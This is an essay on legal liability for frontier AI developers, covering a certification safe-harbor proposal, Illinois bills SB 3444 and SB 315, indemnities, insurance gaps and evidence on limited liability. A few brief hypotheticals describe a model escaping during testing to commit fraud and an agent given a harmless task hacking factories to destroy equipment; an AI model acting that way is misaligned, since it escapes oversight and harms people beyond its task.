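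The protection would not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, meaning much more careless than ordinary negligence requires. It would not cover harm from the developer's own use of a model either, such as fraud committed by a model that escaped during testing. But it would cover ordinary carelessness. Suppose a certified developer forgets to switch on a safeguard, and a criminal uses its model to steal $20 million from pensioners. The pensioners could sue only the criminal, whom the police may never find.

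Ball wants several certifiers to compete, both to keep costs down and to discover which methods work. Developers could respond by choosing the most lenient one. Ball argues that if a certifier ignored violations, the commission could revoke its licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection, so careful developers would avoid certifiers whose other clients took risks.

This might work with many developers and many certifiers. But if most of the leading developers chose the same certifier, the commission might hesitate to expose all of them to lawsuits at once. Certifiers would also have the same reason to please their customers as the paid auditors that Weil criticises.

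Ball suggests some weaker versions, such as applying the full protection only to accidents that cause less than, say, $500 million of property damage. Above that, courts would presume that a certified developer had taken reasonable care, but victims could try to prove otherwise. This is easier to defend than full protection for every accident, because it rewards certification and still gives the victims of a disaster a chance of compensation.

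In spring 2026, Connecticut's legislature passed a bill for a voluntary pilot programme in which independent organisations would assess AI systems, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?* The programme resembles the certification half of Ball's proposal.

### Illinois Senate Bill 3444

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), or SB 3444, which OpenAI backed, would have required much less of developers. It would have covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing power.

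The shield applied only to harms involving at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of property damage. The harm also had to occur either because someone used the model to create or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or because the model acted without meaningful human intervention in a way that would be a crime if a person did it.

To qualify, a developer had to publish a safety protocol and follow it before releasing the model. The protocol had to summarise how the developer tested for catastrophic risks, what level of risk would make it act, what precautions it took and how it protected the model from theft. At release, the developer also had to publish a summary of its test results. It could remove trade secrets from both documents.

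The bill set no minimum standard for the tests or precautions, so a developer could qualify for the liability shield by following a weak protocol. It could skip the documents if it did not expect the model to differ materially from one it had already evaluated in a similar way. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to follow the European Union's code of practice or by letting a federal agency test its models. OpenAI had raised this idea with California's governor in Lehane (2025), *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*.

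Only developers that caused the harm intentionally or recklessly would lose the liability shield. A careless developer would keep it, which creates a strange incentive around the threshold where the shield begins. If a careless developer's model helped a terrorist kill 99 people and courts awarded $10 million for each death, the developer could owe $990 million, but if the terrorist killed 100 people, the developer would owe nothing.

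SB 3444 and Ball's full protection would cover quite different accidents. The table assumes that the developer was careless, but not reckless or grossly negligent, and met the conditions for each shield.

| Accident | Could victims make the developer pay under ordinary negligence law? | Under Ball's full protection? | Under SB 3444? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A criminal uses the model to steal $20 million | Possibly | No | Possibly |
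| A terrorist uses the model to make a biological weapon that kills 1,000 people | Possibly | No | No |
| An agent with a harmless task hacks into factories and destroys $2 billion of equipment | Possibly | Possibly, because nobody misused it | No |

#### Criticism and defeat

Munis (2026) reports in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* that Anthropic opposed the bill as a "get-out-of-jail-free card". Anat Lior, a law professor who specialises in AI liability, told Munis that liability for highly dangerous activities does not usually depend on a company's intent or recklessness, and that intent would be very hard to prove in an AI case. Weil called the bill "pretty indefensible" because it would give developers almost complete protection from liability for extreme events in return for very little. OpenAI replied that the bill would reduce the risk of serious harm while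 still letting people and businesses use the technology.

Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a group that supported a competing bill, cited a poll of people in Illinois. As quoted in Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026), the poll asked "whether they think AI companies should be exempt from liability". Ninety per cent were against exemption, which Wisor used to argue that the bill had little chance. The figure is hard to interpret without the exact question and the sample. Opposition to an exemption is also weak evidence of what people would think of liability protection that developers had to earn by meeting strict safety standards.

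OpenAI changed its position in May. "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444," its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate in written testimony that Transformer obtained. Niedermeyer said OpenAI had supported the bill for other reasons and had been silent about the safe harbor. Her explanation is hard to accept, because the safe harbor was the bill's central provision and the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI".

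SB 3444 never left committee. On 22 May the Senate sent it back to the committee that assigns bills, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic supported a different bill, SB 315, which requires independent audits.

### What developers can do by contract

Developers can use disclaimers to limit their customers' claims, without needing a statute. According to Hyperdimensional, American courts stopped enforcing disclaimers of liability for physical products in the mid-twentieth century, but they still generally enforce software companies' disclaimers, even though consumers cannot negotiate them.

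A contract can also move a loss from one company to another through an indemnity, a promise to cover somebody else's legal costs. Cloud computing companies routinely indemnify customers for low-risk uses of their services. The Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) argues that frontier developers do the reverse, using contracts to push liability onto smaller companies that can barely test or fix the models. Its model bill on catastrophic harm would ban liability waivers and void clauses that force others to indemnify a developer.

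These terms do not ordinarily bind an injured outsider. As van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) explain in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, a company owes a duty of reasonable care, independently of any contract, to everyone it foreseeably puts at risk.

Suppose a start-up builds a medical tool on a developer's model and promises to indemnify the developer. A court finds that the developer's carelessness injured a patient and awards $10 million. The patient can collect the full sum from the developer, which then claims reimbursement from the start-up. If the start-up has only $1 million, the developer bears the other $9 million. The indemnity does not affect the patient's rights, but a developer with many rich customers could pass on most of its losses and would have less reason to be careful.

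Ball has suggested making contracts the main way of sharing AI risks. AI systems would negotiate terms for each use, and the developer might accept much more of the risk for a florist than for a hospital. In return, developers would be protected from tort claims. One reader of Hyperdimensional objected that the hard cases involve bystanders, who have no contract with the developer and no reason to accept its terms. If a careless developer does not pay for a bystander's injury, the bystander has to, even though the developer could have prevented it far more easily.

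Ball says that the contracts could include compensation for bystanders and that lawmakers could set minimum terms. But a bystander's compensation would then depend on the minimum the legislature had chosen rather than on what a court thought the injury was worth. Ball also accepts that the system would not suit catastrophes.

### Does liability slow innovation?

Ball warns in the same essay that tort liability could bring the software industry's dynamism to a "dramatic halt". Economists have measured the effect of liability in other industries and found that it depends heavily on how much liability companies face and who bears it.

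Viscusi and Moore (1993), in *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, examined how expected liability costs affected research spending and new products at manufacturing companies. Low and moderate costs were associated with more innovation, and very high costs with less. At the average level of these costs, liability raised research spending as a share of sales by 15 per cent, for example from 2 per cent to 2.3 per cent. The effect was stronger for research into products than into manufacturing methods, which is consistent with companies trying to design safer products.

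The result is evidence against the view that any liability harms innovation, but it does not show how AI developers would respond. A developer that faced one or two claims a year over faulty advice might respond like the average manufacturer, while one that could lose everything in a single case might respond like the companies with very high costs. Viscusi and Moore also used American data from 1980 to 1984, when few of the products they studied could have harmed millions of people at once.

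#### Medical implants

The best evidence for Ball's view comes from medical implants. Around 1990, jaw implants made by a small company called Vitek failed in many patients. Vitek went bankrupt, so patients sued the chemical company DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in the implants. Other large suppliers saw that they could be sued in the same way.

Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, used this sudden increase in suppliers' risk as a natural experiment. They compared how innovation changed afterward in affected and unaffected technologies. Innovation in implants fell sharply, but the suppliers' patenting of polymers did not change significantly.

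If an AI developer earned $5 million a year from hospitals but expected $50 million a year in claims for harm to their patients, it might stop selling to hospitals. Hospitals could then lose useful medical tools even if the developer's research continued. A study that looked only at the developer's research budget would miss this loss.

The comparison has limits, because a polymer supplier does not design the implant, while a developer's training largely determines how its model behaves. The study therefore supports protecting suppliers from liability for mistakes they could not prevent, such as a hospital's careless changes to a model. It gives much weaker support for protecting a developer that carelessly released a dangerous model.

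#### Lawsuits against device makers

Galasso and Luo (2024), in *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, found that lawsuits against medical device companies slowed the introduction of new devices. But the decline did not spread to other categories of device, the companies did not patent less, and they appeared to develop safer devices afterwards. Patients may therefore have been better off without some of the lost products.

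Reducing liability does not always increase innovation either. *Does Tort Reform Actually Stifle Medtech Innovation?* (Crotti, 2016) describes earlier work by the same economists, which found that researchers filed 14 per cent fewer patents for medical devices in American states that passed laws limiting liability for medical malpractice. The drop was largest in specialties such as surgery, where patients often sue. Patents likely fell because doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits were less interested in buying safer equipment. Hospitals and banks that use AI might similarly pay less for safety if they owed less for accidents.

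#### The vaccine compensation scheme

In the early 1980s, lawsuits over a whooping cough vaccine led some American manufacturers to raise their prices steeply or leave the market. Congress responded in 1986 with an act that set up a compensation scheme for injuries from routine childhood vaccines. Before suing, injured people must claim from a federal fund, which manufacturers finance through a tax of 75 cents for each disease that a dose protects against. Claimants do not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but the fund pays at most $250,000 for pain and suffering. In *Bruesewitz v. Wyeth* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the 1986 act also bars people from suing manufacturers over a vaccine's design.

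Ball cites estimates that about 85 per cent of the scheme's money reaches victims, compared with about 50 per cent in tort cases. The scheme is also a good example of a liability shield that helped keep a useful product available.

But the liability shield for vaccine makers requires more than a published safety plan. The government has to approve each vaccine before anyone can sell it, and injured people have a fund to claim from. Neither SB 3444 nor Ball's proposal includes a fund or requires government approval of a model. The vaccine scheme also relies on a list of injuries. Officials presume that a vaccine caused a listed injury if it appears soon enough after a dose. They could probably write such a list for some medical uses of AI, but not for everything a general-purpose model might do.

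### Regulation first, with lawsuits in support

Van der Merwe and colleagues agree with Ball that tort law cannot govern frontier AI by itself. One reason is that victims may never trace their losses to an AI model. Most cases settle, so other developers learn little from them about what courts expect, and those that continue can take years. Judges also sometimes limit liability for enormous losses because they consider such liability unfair. Van der Merwe and colleagues would probably choose regulation over tort law if they had to pick one, since regulation can require precautions before anyone is hurt.

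They still want to keep both. Tort law already applies while legislatures are still arguing about rules, and companies find it harder to influence dozens of courts than one regulator. Tort liability also makes breaking the rules more expensive. Suppose a developer could save $50 million by skipping a required test, with a 10 per cent chance of being caught and fined $100 million by the regulator. The expected fine is only $10 million. If skipping the test also added $60 million in expected damages, the developer would do better to run the test.

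Under ordinary negligence law, following the rules is evidence, though not conclusive, that a developer took reasonable care. A developer could therefore already show a jury its clean audits and get part of the reward Ball proposes. The jury could still find the developer careless if it had ignored a danger that the rules did not mention.

This matters a great deal for AI because regulators will often lag behind the technology. For example, the rules might require tests for help with biological weapons when a developer's researchers notice that a new model is unusually good at disabling power grids. The risk of liability gives the developer a financial reason to investigate, but under a shield, running the required tests might be enough to avoid liability. Van der Merwe and colleagues think a broad, unconditional shield would be a mistake. They do not rule out a shield for developers that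 meet certain standards, but they warn that it could stop safety practices from improving beyond those standards.

Illinois eventually passed a law without SB 3444's shield. Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, making Illinois the first American state to require large AI developers to hire independent auditors, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. Developers must also publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks. Most of the act takes effect in January 2027, but the audits do not start until 2028. According to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, only state officials can enforce the act, so an injured person could not sue under it. They could still bring an ordinary negligence claim, and a court might treat a breach of the act as evidence that the developer was careless.

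## Could the harm exceed what AI developers can pay?

Limited liability makes no difference to victims as long as the developer and its insurers can pay the damages. The largest developers could easily pay damages for a single death, and some might be able to cover a disaster as costly as Hurricane Katrina. Most of them could not cover a loss of more than $1 trillion, and a small developer could go bankrupt over far less.

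### Anthropic's cash and commitments

Anthropic is the easiest independent developer to assess because it had to publish its accounts before selling shares to the public. Based on its filing of 26 October 2026, *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports $122 billion in cash and short-term investments, while Mowshowitz puts the money on hand at $131 billion. Among companies other than banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway had larger cash reserves at the end of June, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026).

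Anthropic (2026) reported that it has since received about $91.6 billion from its public share sale in November and another $26.0 billion from seven technology companies. Added to Mowshowitz's figure, that makes about $249 billion, before fees and any spending in the meantime. An amended filing lists $146.6 billion of "liquidity" at the end of September, but Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, points out that this includes a credit line. Lenders might refuse to lend after a disaster, and any loan would add an equal debt.

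Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that its purchase commitments and leases come to about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Mowshowitz put the total at roughly $800 billion, based on the October filing. Tully looked at seven contracts worth $630 billion and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 per cent of that amount, or $441 billion.

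The suppliers have not yet provided most of the computing power, so these commitments differ from ordinary debts. Anthropic, whose revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter, expects to pay for the computing power out of future revenue. But because of the commitments, the cash Anthropic holds today is a poor guide to what victims could collect. If a model caused a disaster in 2027 and the courts took four years to award damages, Anthropic might have spent most of that cash by then.

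The largest damages bill Anthropic has faced so far was small by comparison. It agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors who accused it of downloading pirated copies of their books. Its insurance did not cover the whole sum, according to Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The company paid the first $450 million in August 2026, as *Anthropic IPO Preview* recounts. The full settlement was little more than 1 per cent of Anthropic's cash, so limited liability did not reduce its shareholders' losses.

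Sellers also reports that the company has given indemnities with no upper limit. AI developers usually promise to cover copyright claims against their customers but not claims for injuries, according to *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from CSIS, a Washington think tank. Paying thousands of these copyright claims could still leave developers with less money for accident victims.

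### Other developers and the $20 billion test

In 2025, Trout asked which developers could survive an unexpected bill for $20 billion, roughly the most that commercial insurers would cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon easily could, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Most start-ups probably could not. Trout thought Anthropic and OpenAI might survive only if investors put in more money. Anthropic was then worth about $60 billion and had revenue of about $2 billion a year. Elon Musk's xAI looked safer, because Musk could rescue it and it controlled a valuable supercomputer.

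Anthropic could now pay $20 billion without help, because it has several times that amount in cash. xAI has become part of SpaceX, a much larger company. OpenAI is still private and does not publish full accounts, but its latest valuation target was $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026). At that valuation, it could raise $20 billion by selling new shares worth less than 2 per cent of the company, provided the accident had not scared investors away.

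The result for small developers has probably not changed. In mid-2025 Cohere, a Canadian company that sells AI models to businesses, had revenue of about $100 million a year. Mistral, a French company that lets anyone download many of its models, had about $30 million. Both have probably grown a great deal since, but even a hundredfold increase would bring Mistral's revenue to only $3 billion.

| Developer | Most recent figures | Could it pay $20 billion? |
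|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Net assets in the hundreds of billions (2025); more cash than Anthropic (June 2026) | Yes |
| Anthropic | About $249 billion in cash after its share sales, before fees and recent spending | Yes |
| OpenAI | Valuation target of $1.25 trillion (2026) | Probably, by selling shares |
| Cohere | Revenue of about $100 million a year (2025) | Probably not |
| Mistral | Revenue of about $30 million a year and a valuation of about $6 billion (2025) | Probably not |

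People who download a model usually pay nothing, so the developer's income does not grow with the number of people its model could harm. Some developers of downloadable models are rich anyway, including Meta, which released the Llama models.

A developer that passes Trout's test might still be unable to pay for some accidents, because $20 billion is a limit on insurance, not an estimate of harm.

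### Why a high market value is not enough

Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, about six times the most cash it could have had at the time. Most of the difference reflects profits that investors expect in the future, which a court cannot seize. If one of its models caused a disaster, customers might leave and governments might ban the model, so the share price would fall just when the company needed to sell more shares. The price can move a long way even without an accident. Tully reports that in late October investors expected a valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2 trillion.

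Market value still matters, because a developer with a healthy business can raise money to pay its victims. Suppose a developer has $100 billion in cash and owes $150 billion in damages, but investors think the business itself is worth $400 billion. It can sell $50 billion of new shares and pay the damages in full, though its existing shareholders will then own a smaller part of the company.

Victims can also take shares instead of cash. The Californian utility PG&E went bankrupt in 2019 after its power lines started deadly wildfires, and it paid half of a $13.5 billion settlement with victims in its own shares. This may work less well for an AI developer, because a utility owns its power lines and its customers cannot easily leave.

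An AI developer is more fragile, because its main assets are its software, reputation and staff. Trout notes that such assets often fetch little after a bankruptcy, and that California does not enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor. A rival might pay a lot for a bankrupt developer's model, but probably not if that model had caused the disaster. Anthropic also has few data centres to sell, because it rents most of its computing power. Its capital spending in the first half of 2026 was only $482 million, according to Tully, although it now plans to buy more of its own chips.

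Some of a corporate group's assets may belong to a company that victims cannot sue. Victims with a claim only against Google DeepMind could not seize Google's data centres, even though Alphabet owns both companies. In practice, they could probably sue Google too, because it sells the Gemini models.

### The order in which creditors collect

When an American company goes bankrupt, lenders with collateral collect first, up to the value of that collateral. Companies that borrow to buy AI chips often pledge the chips as collateral, so victims might get nothing from the chips' sale. The costs of the bankruptcy come next, followed by certain wages and taxes. Accident victims then share what remains with suppliers and lenders without collateral, in proportion to their claims. Shareholders come last and usually get nothing. German and English law also treat accident victims as ordinary creditors.

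Computing contracts could reduce what victims recover by more than secured loans would. If a bankrupt developer abandons a ten-year contract, the supplier can claim the lost payments, minus what it saves and what it can earn by renting the computers to someone else. Those claims would be larger after an AI disaster that reduced demand for computing power.

Suppose a developer has $200 billion left when it goes bankrupt after a disaster.

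| Creditors | Amount they claim | Amount they receive |
|---|---|---|
| Lenders with collateral | $30 billion | $30 billion |
| Bankruptcy costs, wages and taxes | $2 billion | $2 billion |
| Victims | $125 billion | $49 billion |
| Computing suppliers | $300 billion | $119 billion |

The developer had more than enough money to compensate the victims, but they recover only about 40 per cent of their losses. They would recover more if they collected their damages well before the bankruptcy, but lawsuits with thousands of claimants often take years.

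Some of the suppliers, such as Google, are also shareholders. Rijo reports that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud services. If Anthropic went bankrupt, limited liability would protect Google as a shareholder, and Google could also claim money as a supplier, leaving less for victims. A court could order that victims be paid before Google if Google had behaved improperly, but owning shares alone would not normally justify this.

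A legislature could improve the victims' position without changing limited liability. If the law ranked the victims ahead of the suppliers, the victims in the example would collect their full $125 billion and the suppliers would receive $43 billion. This seems fairer than the present order, because suppliers, unlike accident victims, can bargain over the risk. It would also make computing power more expensive for developers that suppliers considered dangerous, which might also be useful.

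### What insurers cover

Liability insurance is especially valuable to victims because other creditors usually cannot claim the payout. But AI developers have very little insurance compared with the harm they might cause. According to CSIS, OpenAI reportedly had up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks in October 2025. Specialist insurers offer at most $25 million to $50 million per customer. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered insuring themselves through a subsidiary, which would add no outside money.

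Anthropic told investors in its IPO filing that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents (Zeballos-Roig, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*, 2026). It added that the whole insurance industry may lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every conceivable risk before they sell shares, so the warning is weak evidence that a catastrophe is likely. Its claim about insurers is more convincing, because brokers say much the same. An executive at Aon, the broker that arranged OpenAI's cover, said that insurers did not yet have enough capacity for the companies that build AI models.

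Insurers have good reasons to be cautious. AI mistakes have cost companies anything from the 812 Canadian dollars Air Canada had to pay over its chatbot's false advice to Anthropic's $1.5 billion, so past claims are a poor guide to the cost of the next one. One faulty model could also lead to thousands of claims at once.

Most ordinary business insurance policies cover AI only because insurers didn't think to exclude it, but that is changing. CSIS reports that more than 60 American insurers applied to exclude AI in 2026, and that state regulators have approved over 80 per cent of such requests. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to use an exclusion once it is approved, and AIG says it has no current plans to use its own.

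These exclusions mainly affect hospitals, banks and other businesses that use AI. But they could also hurt people harmed by a small developer's AI, because the business that used it may be the only defendant able to pay. If a hospital's insurance no longer covered a faulty AI diagnosis, for instance, a patient might have to rely on what the hospital itself could pay.

The Geneva Association, an insurance research group, compared 14 AI risks with eight kinds of business insurance and found that cover was fully available in only 13 of the 112 combinations. That count overstates the gap, because a business needs only one policy that covers a given risk, and some combinations are irrelevant, such as employment insurance for a patent dispute. General and product liability policies still covered physical injury and property damage.

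Insurance cover for catastrophes is much worse. Trout thinks existing policies almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear harm and failures of critical infrastructure, so a developer's insurers might pay nothing if an AI agent shut down a power grid. Policies also cap the payout for a single underlying mistake. If one faulty update injured 5,000 people, the insurer could treat all their claims as one, and a $50 million limit would leave $10,000 for each person.

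### Harms of three sizes

At $10 million per life, damages for a single death would be less than Anthropic's revenue for an hour and a half, so limited liability would not affect the claim. Even Cohere in 2025 could have paid $10 million from its revenue or insurance, though with difficulty. But if the same fault killed 1,000 people, damages would be $10 billion, which could be many times what a company of Cohere's size can pay.

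Hurricane Katrina did about $125 billion of damage in 2005. A developer whose model caused a disaster that large might not owe the full amount, because some of the loss might be purely financial. Alphabet could probably pay the full amount if it had to. Anthropic had about twice that much in cash after its share sales, but as the bankruptcy example shows, victims might not receive it if customers left and suppliers made large claims. OpenAI would probably have to find new investors to pay the full amount. Cohere and Mistral would leave nearly all of the damage unpaid, and limited liability would protect their much richer shareholders, such as Nvidia, which has invested in both.

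A loss of $1 trillion would be about four times Anthropic's cash. It would use up almost all the spare capital of American property and casualty insurers, which Trout estimates at around $1.1 trillion and which has to cover every kind of claim they insure. Alphabet might be able to pay more than its net assets, because its advertising business could survive an AI disaster and help pay the damages over many years. Limited liability would save the other developers' shareholders hundreds of billions of dollars, if courts could otherwise have collected that money from them.

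| Developer | Would limited liability affect a $10 million claim? | A $125 billion claim? | A claim of over $1 trillion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | No | Probably not | Possibly |
| Anthropic | No | Possibly, if other creditors took much of its cash | Yes |
| OpenAI | No | Possibly, unless investors put in more money | Yes |
| Cohere and Mistral | Probably not | Yes | Yes |

The table assumes that victims can sue the company that has the group's money. But a rich parent company could put a model in an uninsured subsidiary with $1 million. If the model then killed even one person, limited liability could leave the family with a tenth of their damages, unless a court made the parent pay.

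## Does limited liability make companies take more risk?

In theory, owners who can lose only what they invested will let their company take more risk than is good for society. Economists have tested this by comparing owners who had a lot to lose with owners who had less. The evidence, mostly from polluting industries and banking, generally supports the theory, although the measured effects are moderate.

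### Toxic waste after the *Bestfoods* ruling

In *Bestfoods* (1998), the US Supreme Court made it harder to charge a parent company for cleaning up after an insolvent subsidiary. *The Limits of Limited Liability* (Akey and Appel, 2021) uses the ruling as a natural experiment, because it changed the law in only part of the country. Before the ruling, appeals courts covering about half of the plants in the study made parents pay if they controlled the subsidiary or, in some places, if they merely had the power to. Courts elsewhere already required claimants to pierce the corporate veil, so parents there gained little from the ruling.

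Akey and Appel looked at how much toxic waste each plant put into the ground between 1994 and 2003. Suppose a company's plants in California, where parent companies had been easy to sue, went from 100 tonnes a year to 110 after the ruling, while its plants in Texas, where parent companies had been hard to sue, went from 100 to 103. Akey and Appel would attribute the 7-tonne difference to the ruling. Comparing plants with the same parent rules out causes that affect the whole company, such as a new chief executive who cares less about pollution.

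Where parents gained protection, their subsidiaries' ground pollution rose by about 5 to 9 per cent over the next five years. The increase was about 17 per cent for subsidiaries of listed companies. Plants without a parent company, which the ruling could not affect, showed no clear change, so something else in those regions, such as the local economy, is unlikely to have caused the increase.

The plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to modify their equipment and processes to reduce pollution, but they did not produce more or hire more people. The increase in pollution was concentrated among subsidiaries with weaker finances. The theory predicts this, because a parent gains nothing from the ruling if its subsidiary can pay for its own clean-up. The increase was also concentrated in companies whose executives earned more when the share price became more volatile.

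Investors seem to have valued the protection. After the Supreme Court heard the case in March 1998, listed parent companies with many plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1 per cent in value relative to other parents. They did not gain again when the court ruled in June, perhaps because investors had already inferred the result from the judges' questions.

The pollution figures have some weaknesses. Companies report their own emissions, though they risk penalties for false reports. Nearly 85 per cent of the records show no ground pollution, so the result depends on a minority of plants and chemicals. But Akey and Appel found an increase of similar size when they looked only at plants that had polluted the ground before the ruling.

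The parents' reasons for changing their behaviour are less clear. *Bestfoods* also gave them a reason to stay out of their subsidiaries' environmental work, because a parent that ran this work could still be liable. Some of the extra pollution may have come from parents withdrawing their experts, rather than from parents worrying less about having to pay for it.

A simpler comparison of large chemical companies found a much bigger difference. Each additional layer of companies within a group was associated with 39 per cent more toxic emissions, according to the Strategic Management Society's *New study suggests major chemical corporations hide most polluting activities in subsidiaries*. This evidence is weaker because groups may put extra layers above plants that were already dirtier.

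### Small firms in dangerous industries

A company can also avoid liability by leaving dangerous work to another firm. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, studied industries where workers may fall ill decades after inhaling a dangerous substance. When American courts expanded liability in the early 1970s, a large manufacturer could either make the work safer or buy the dangerous component from a small firm with few assets.

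The small firm might also close before anyone became ill. Hansmann and Kraakman note that after a company dissolves, state law commonly lets claimants pursue its shareholders for only three to five years, and only for the money the shareholders received from the dissolution. A worker exposed in 1975 who developed cancer in 2000 might have had nobody to sue.

Ringleb and Wiggins found that between 1967 and 1980, the number of small firms grew unusually fast in hazardous industries. They did not report how many of the firms were independent or belonged to larger companies, so Hansmann and Kraakman went too far in inferring that a very large proportion of the new firms existed mainly to avoid liability. However, Barney, Edwards and Ringleb, in *Organizational Responses To Legal Liability*, also found more small-firm production in industries where workers' exposure to hazardous materials created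 a legal risk. Companies in those industries were less likely to carry out every stage of production themselves.

The growth in small firms does not prove that anyone was trying to avoid paying damages. Hamilton (1998), in *Taxation, Fines, and Producer Liability Rules*, showed that stricter liability can attract small firms even if every firm can pay all its damages. If the harm from an accident grows faster than the size of the factory, higher damages make large factories less economical, and the industry may need more small ones. In one version of Hamilton's model, part of the harm rises with the square of a firm's output. If that part becomes four times as costly, the most efficient firm is half as large.

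Leaving dangerous work to a contractor with few assets can also backfire. *Liability and organizational choice* reports that the oil industry contracted out less after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, although Shell announced that it would use independent contractors to carry crude oil to protect itself from liability for spills. A contractor with little to lose may be less careful, and the oil company may end up paying for some of the resulting accidents. An AI developer that left its riskiest testing to a poorly funded start-up could have the same problem.

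Companies also don't always gamble when a large liability threatens them. Gormley and Matsa (2010), in *Growing Out of Trouble?*, studied companies whose workers had been exposed to chemicals later found to cause cancer. These companies tended to buy large, unrelated businesses that generated a lot of cash, which made bankruptcy less likely. Their share prices fell when they announced the purchases, so the managers were probably protecting their own jobs rather than serving shareholders. This supports Easterbrook and Fischel's argument that managers have their own reasons to avoid ruin, even when shareholders have limited liability.

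#### Compulsory insurance for Texan oil drillers

In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring oil and gas drillers to buy cover for damage that they could not pay for themselves. Previously, a small driller could pollute a site and go bankrupt, leaving others to pay for the clean-up. The American Economic Association's *Risky business* describes how Judson Boomhower compared the responses of large and small drillers to the law. Boomhower found that small drillers produced less and caused much less environmental damage. Larger companies with better records made up most of the lost production.

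This is strong evidence that companies behave differently when they cannot avoid paying for the harm they cause. But the Texas law did not change limited liability, so the result is not evidence that the owners have to be the ones who pay. It supports compulsory insurance at least as much as it supports making shareholders liable.

### Banks whose shareholders could owe a second payment

American bank shareholders used to have more to lose than most other shareholders. Weinstein notes that until 1935, shareholders of national banks had double liability, so they could owe the face value of their shares again if the bank failed. Many states applied the same rule to the banks they chartered, while others gave bank shareholders ordinary limited liability. The law professors Jonathan Macey and Geoffrey Miller concluded that double liability worked reasonably well and that shareholders paid significant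 sums under it.

Banks are useful for this question because there were thousands of them and many failed. The economist Richard Grossman found in 2001 that state-chartered banks with double liability took less risk than those without it, though the difference disappeared when financial trouble was widespread. Kris Mitchener and Gary Richardson found in 2013 that banks whose shareholders had extra liability borrowed and lent less for each dollar of capital, so they could survive larger losses.

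Felipe Aldunate and three colleagues compared about 4,200 state-chartered banks of similar size in neighbouring states during the Great Depression, when one might expect double liability to matter least if Grossman was right. Banks with ordinary limited liability got into distress 29 per cent more often than banks whose shareholders had extra liability. If 20 in every 100 banks with extra liability got into distress, about 26 in every 100 with limited liability would have.

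A state that made shareholders pay more might also have had better bank inspectors or a healthier economy. Aldunate and colleagues partly dealt with this by comparing neighbouring states and by using national banks, which had the same rules everywhere, to allow for local conditions. Their result is probably the best evidence that extra shareholder liability can make companies safer.

#### Bankers who married before and after a change in the law

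Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied the people who ran banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. Under the old marriage laws, a husband's creditors could take much of the property his wife had brought to the marriage. States later protected wives' property, but only in new marriages. So two bankers with equally rich wives could have very different amounts at stake, depending on when they married.

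Banks run by men who had married under the new laws borrowed more relative to their capital, were more likely to break lending rules, and lost more in the depression that began in 1873. This suggests that exposing the personal wealth of the people in charge makes them more careful, as supporters of controller liability expect. However, the men who married later may have differed in other ways, such as age.

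Bank shareholders under double liability were in an easier position than the owners of a company that causes an accident. They knew the maximum they could owe, and they owed it mainly to depositors who had chosen to trust the bank. These studies are therefore better evidence of the effects of a capped second payment than of pro rata liability without a cap.

### Did investment survive without limited liability?

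Making owners liable might reduce risk by discouraging investment altogether. California is a good test because shareholders there were liable for their share of company debts until 1931, when large publicly traded companies were already common. Weinstein found that ending the rule had little effect on share prices, and found at best weak evidence that it changed how often people formed companies.

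The way lenders set interest rates may explain why so little changed. When shareholders had to back a company's debts, a bank could lend to it at a lower rate. If this saved the company $50,000 a year in interest, the saving compensated its shareholders for carrying a risk that the bank would otherwise have carried. Ending shareholders' liability removed both their risk and the saving. This explanation applies only to debts negotiated in advance.

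The share-price evidence also has practical weaknesses. The law changed in stages, so investors had plenty of time to anticipate the result. The stock market crashed partway through, which would have made a small effect almost impossible to detect.

American Express kept a similar rule for even longer. Until 1965 its shareholders were personally liable for its debts in proportion to their holdings, yet it became a large company with a public market for its shares. The liability began to look serious in 1963, when a warehouse subsidiary turned out to have issued receipts for huge quantities of salad oil that did not exist. American Express offered about $60 million to settle the claims. Its share price fell sharply, but at least one wealthy investor, Warren Buffett, bought a large stake through his partnership.

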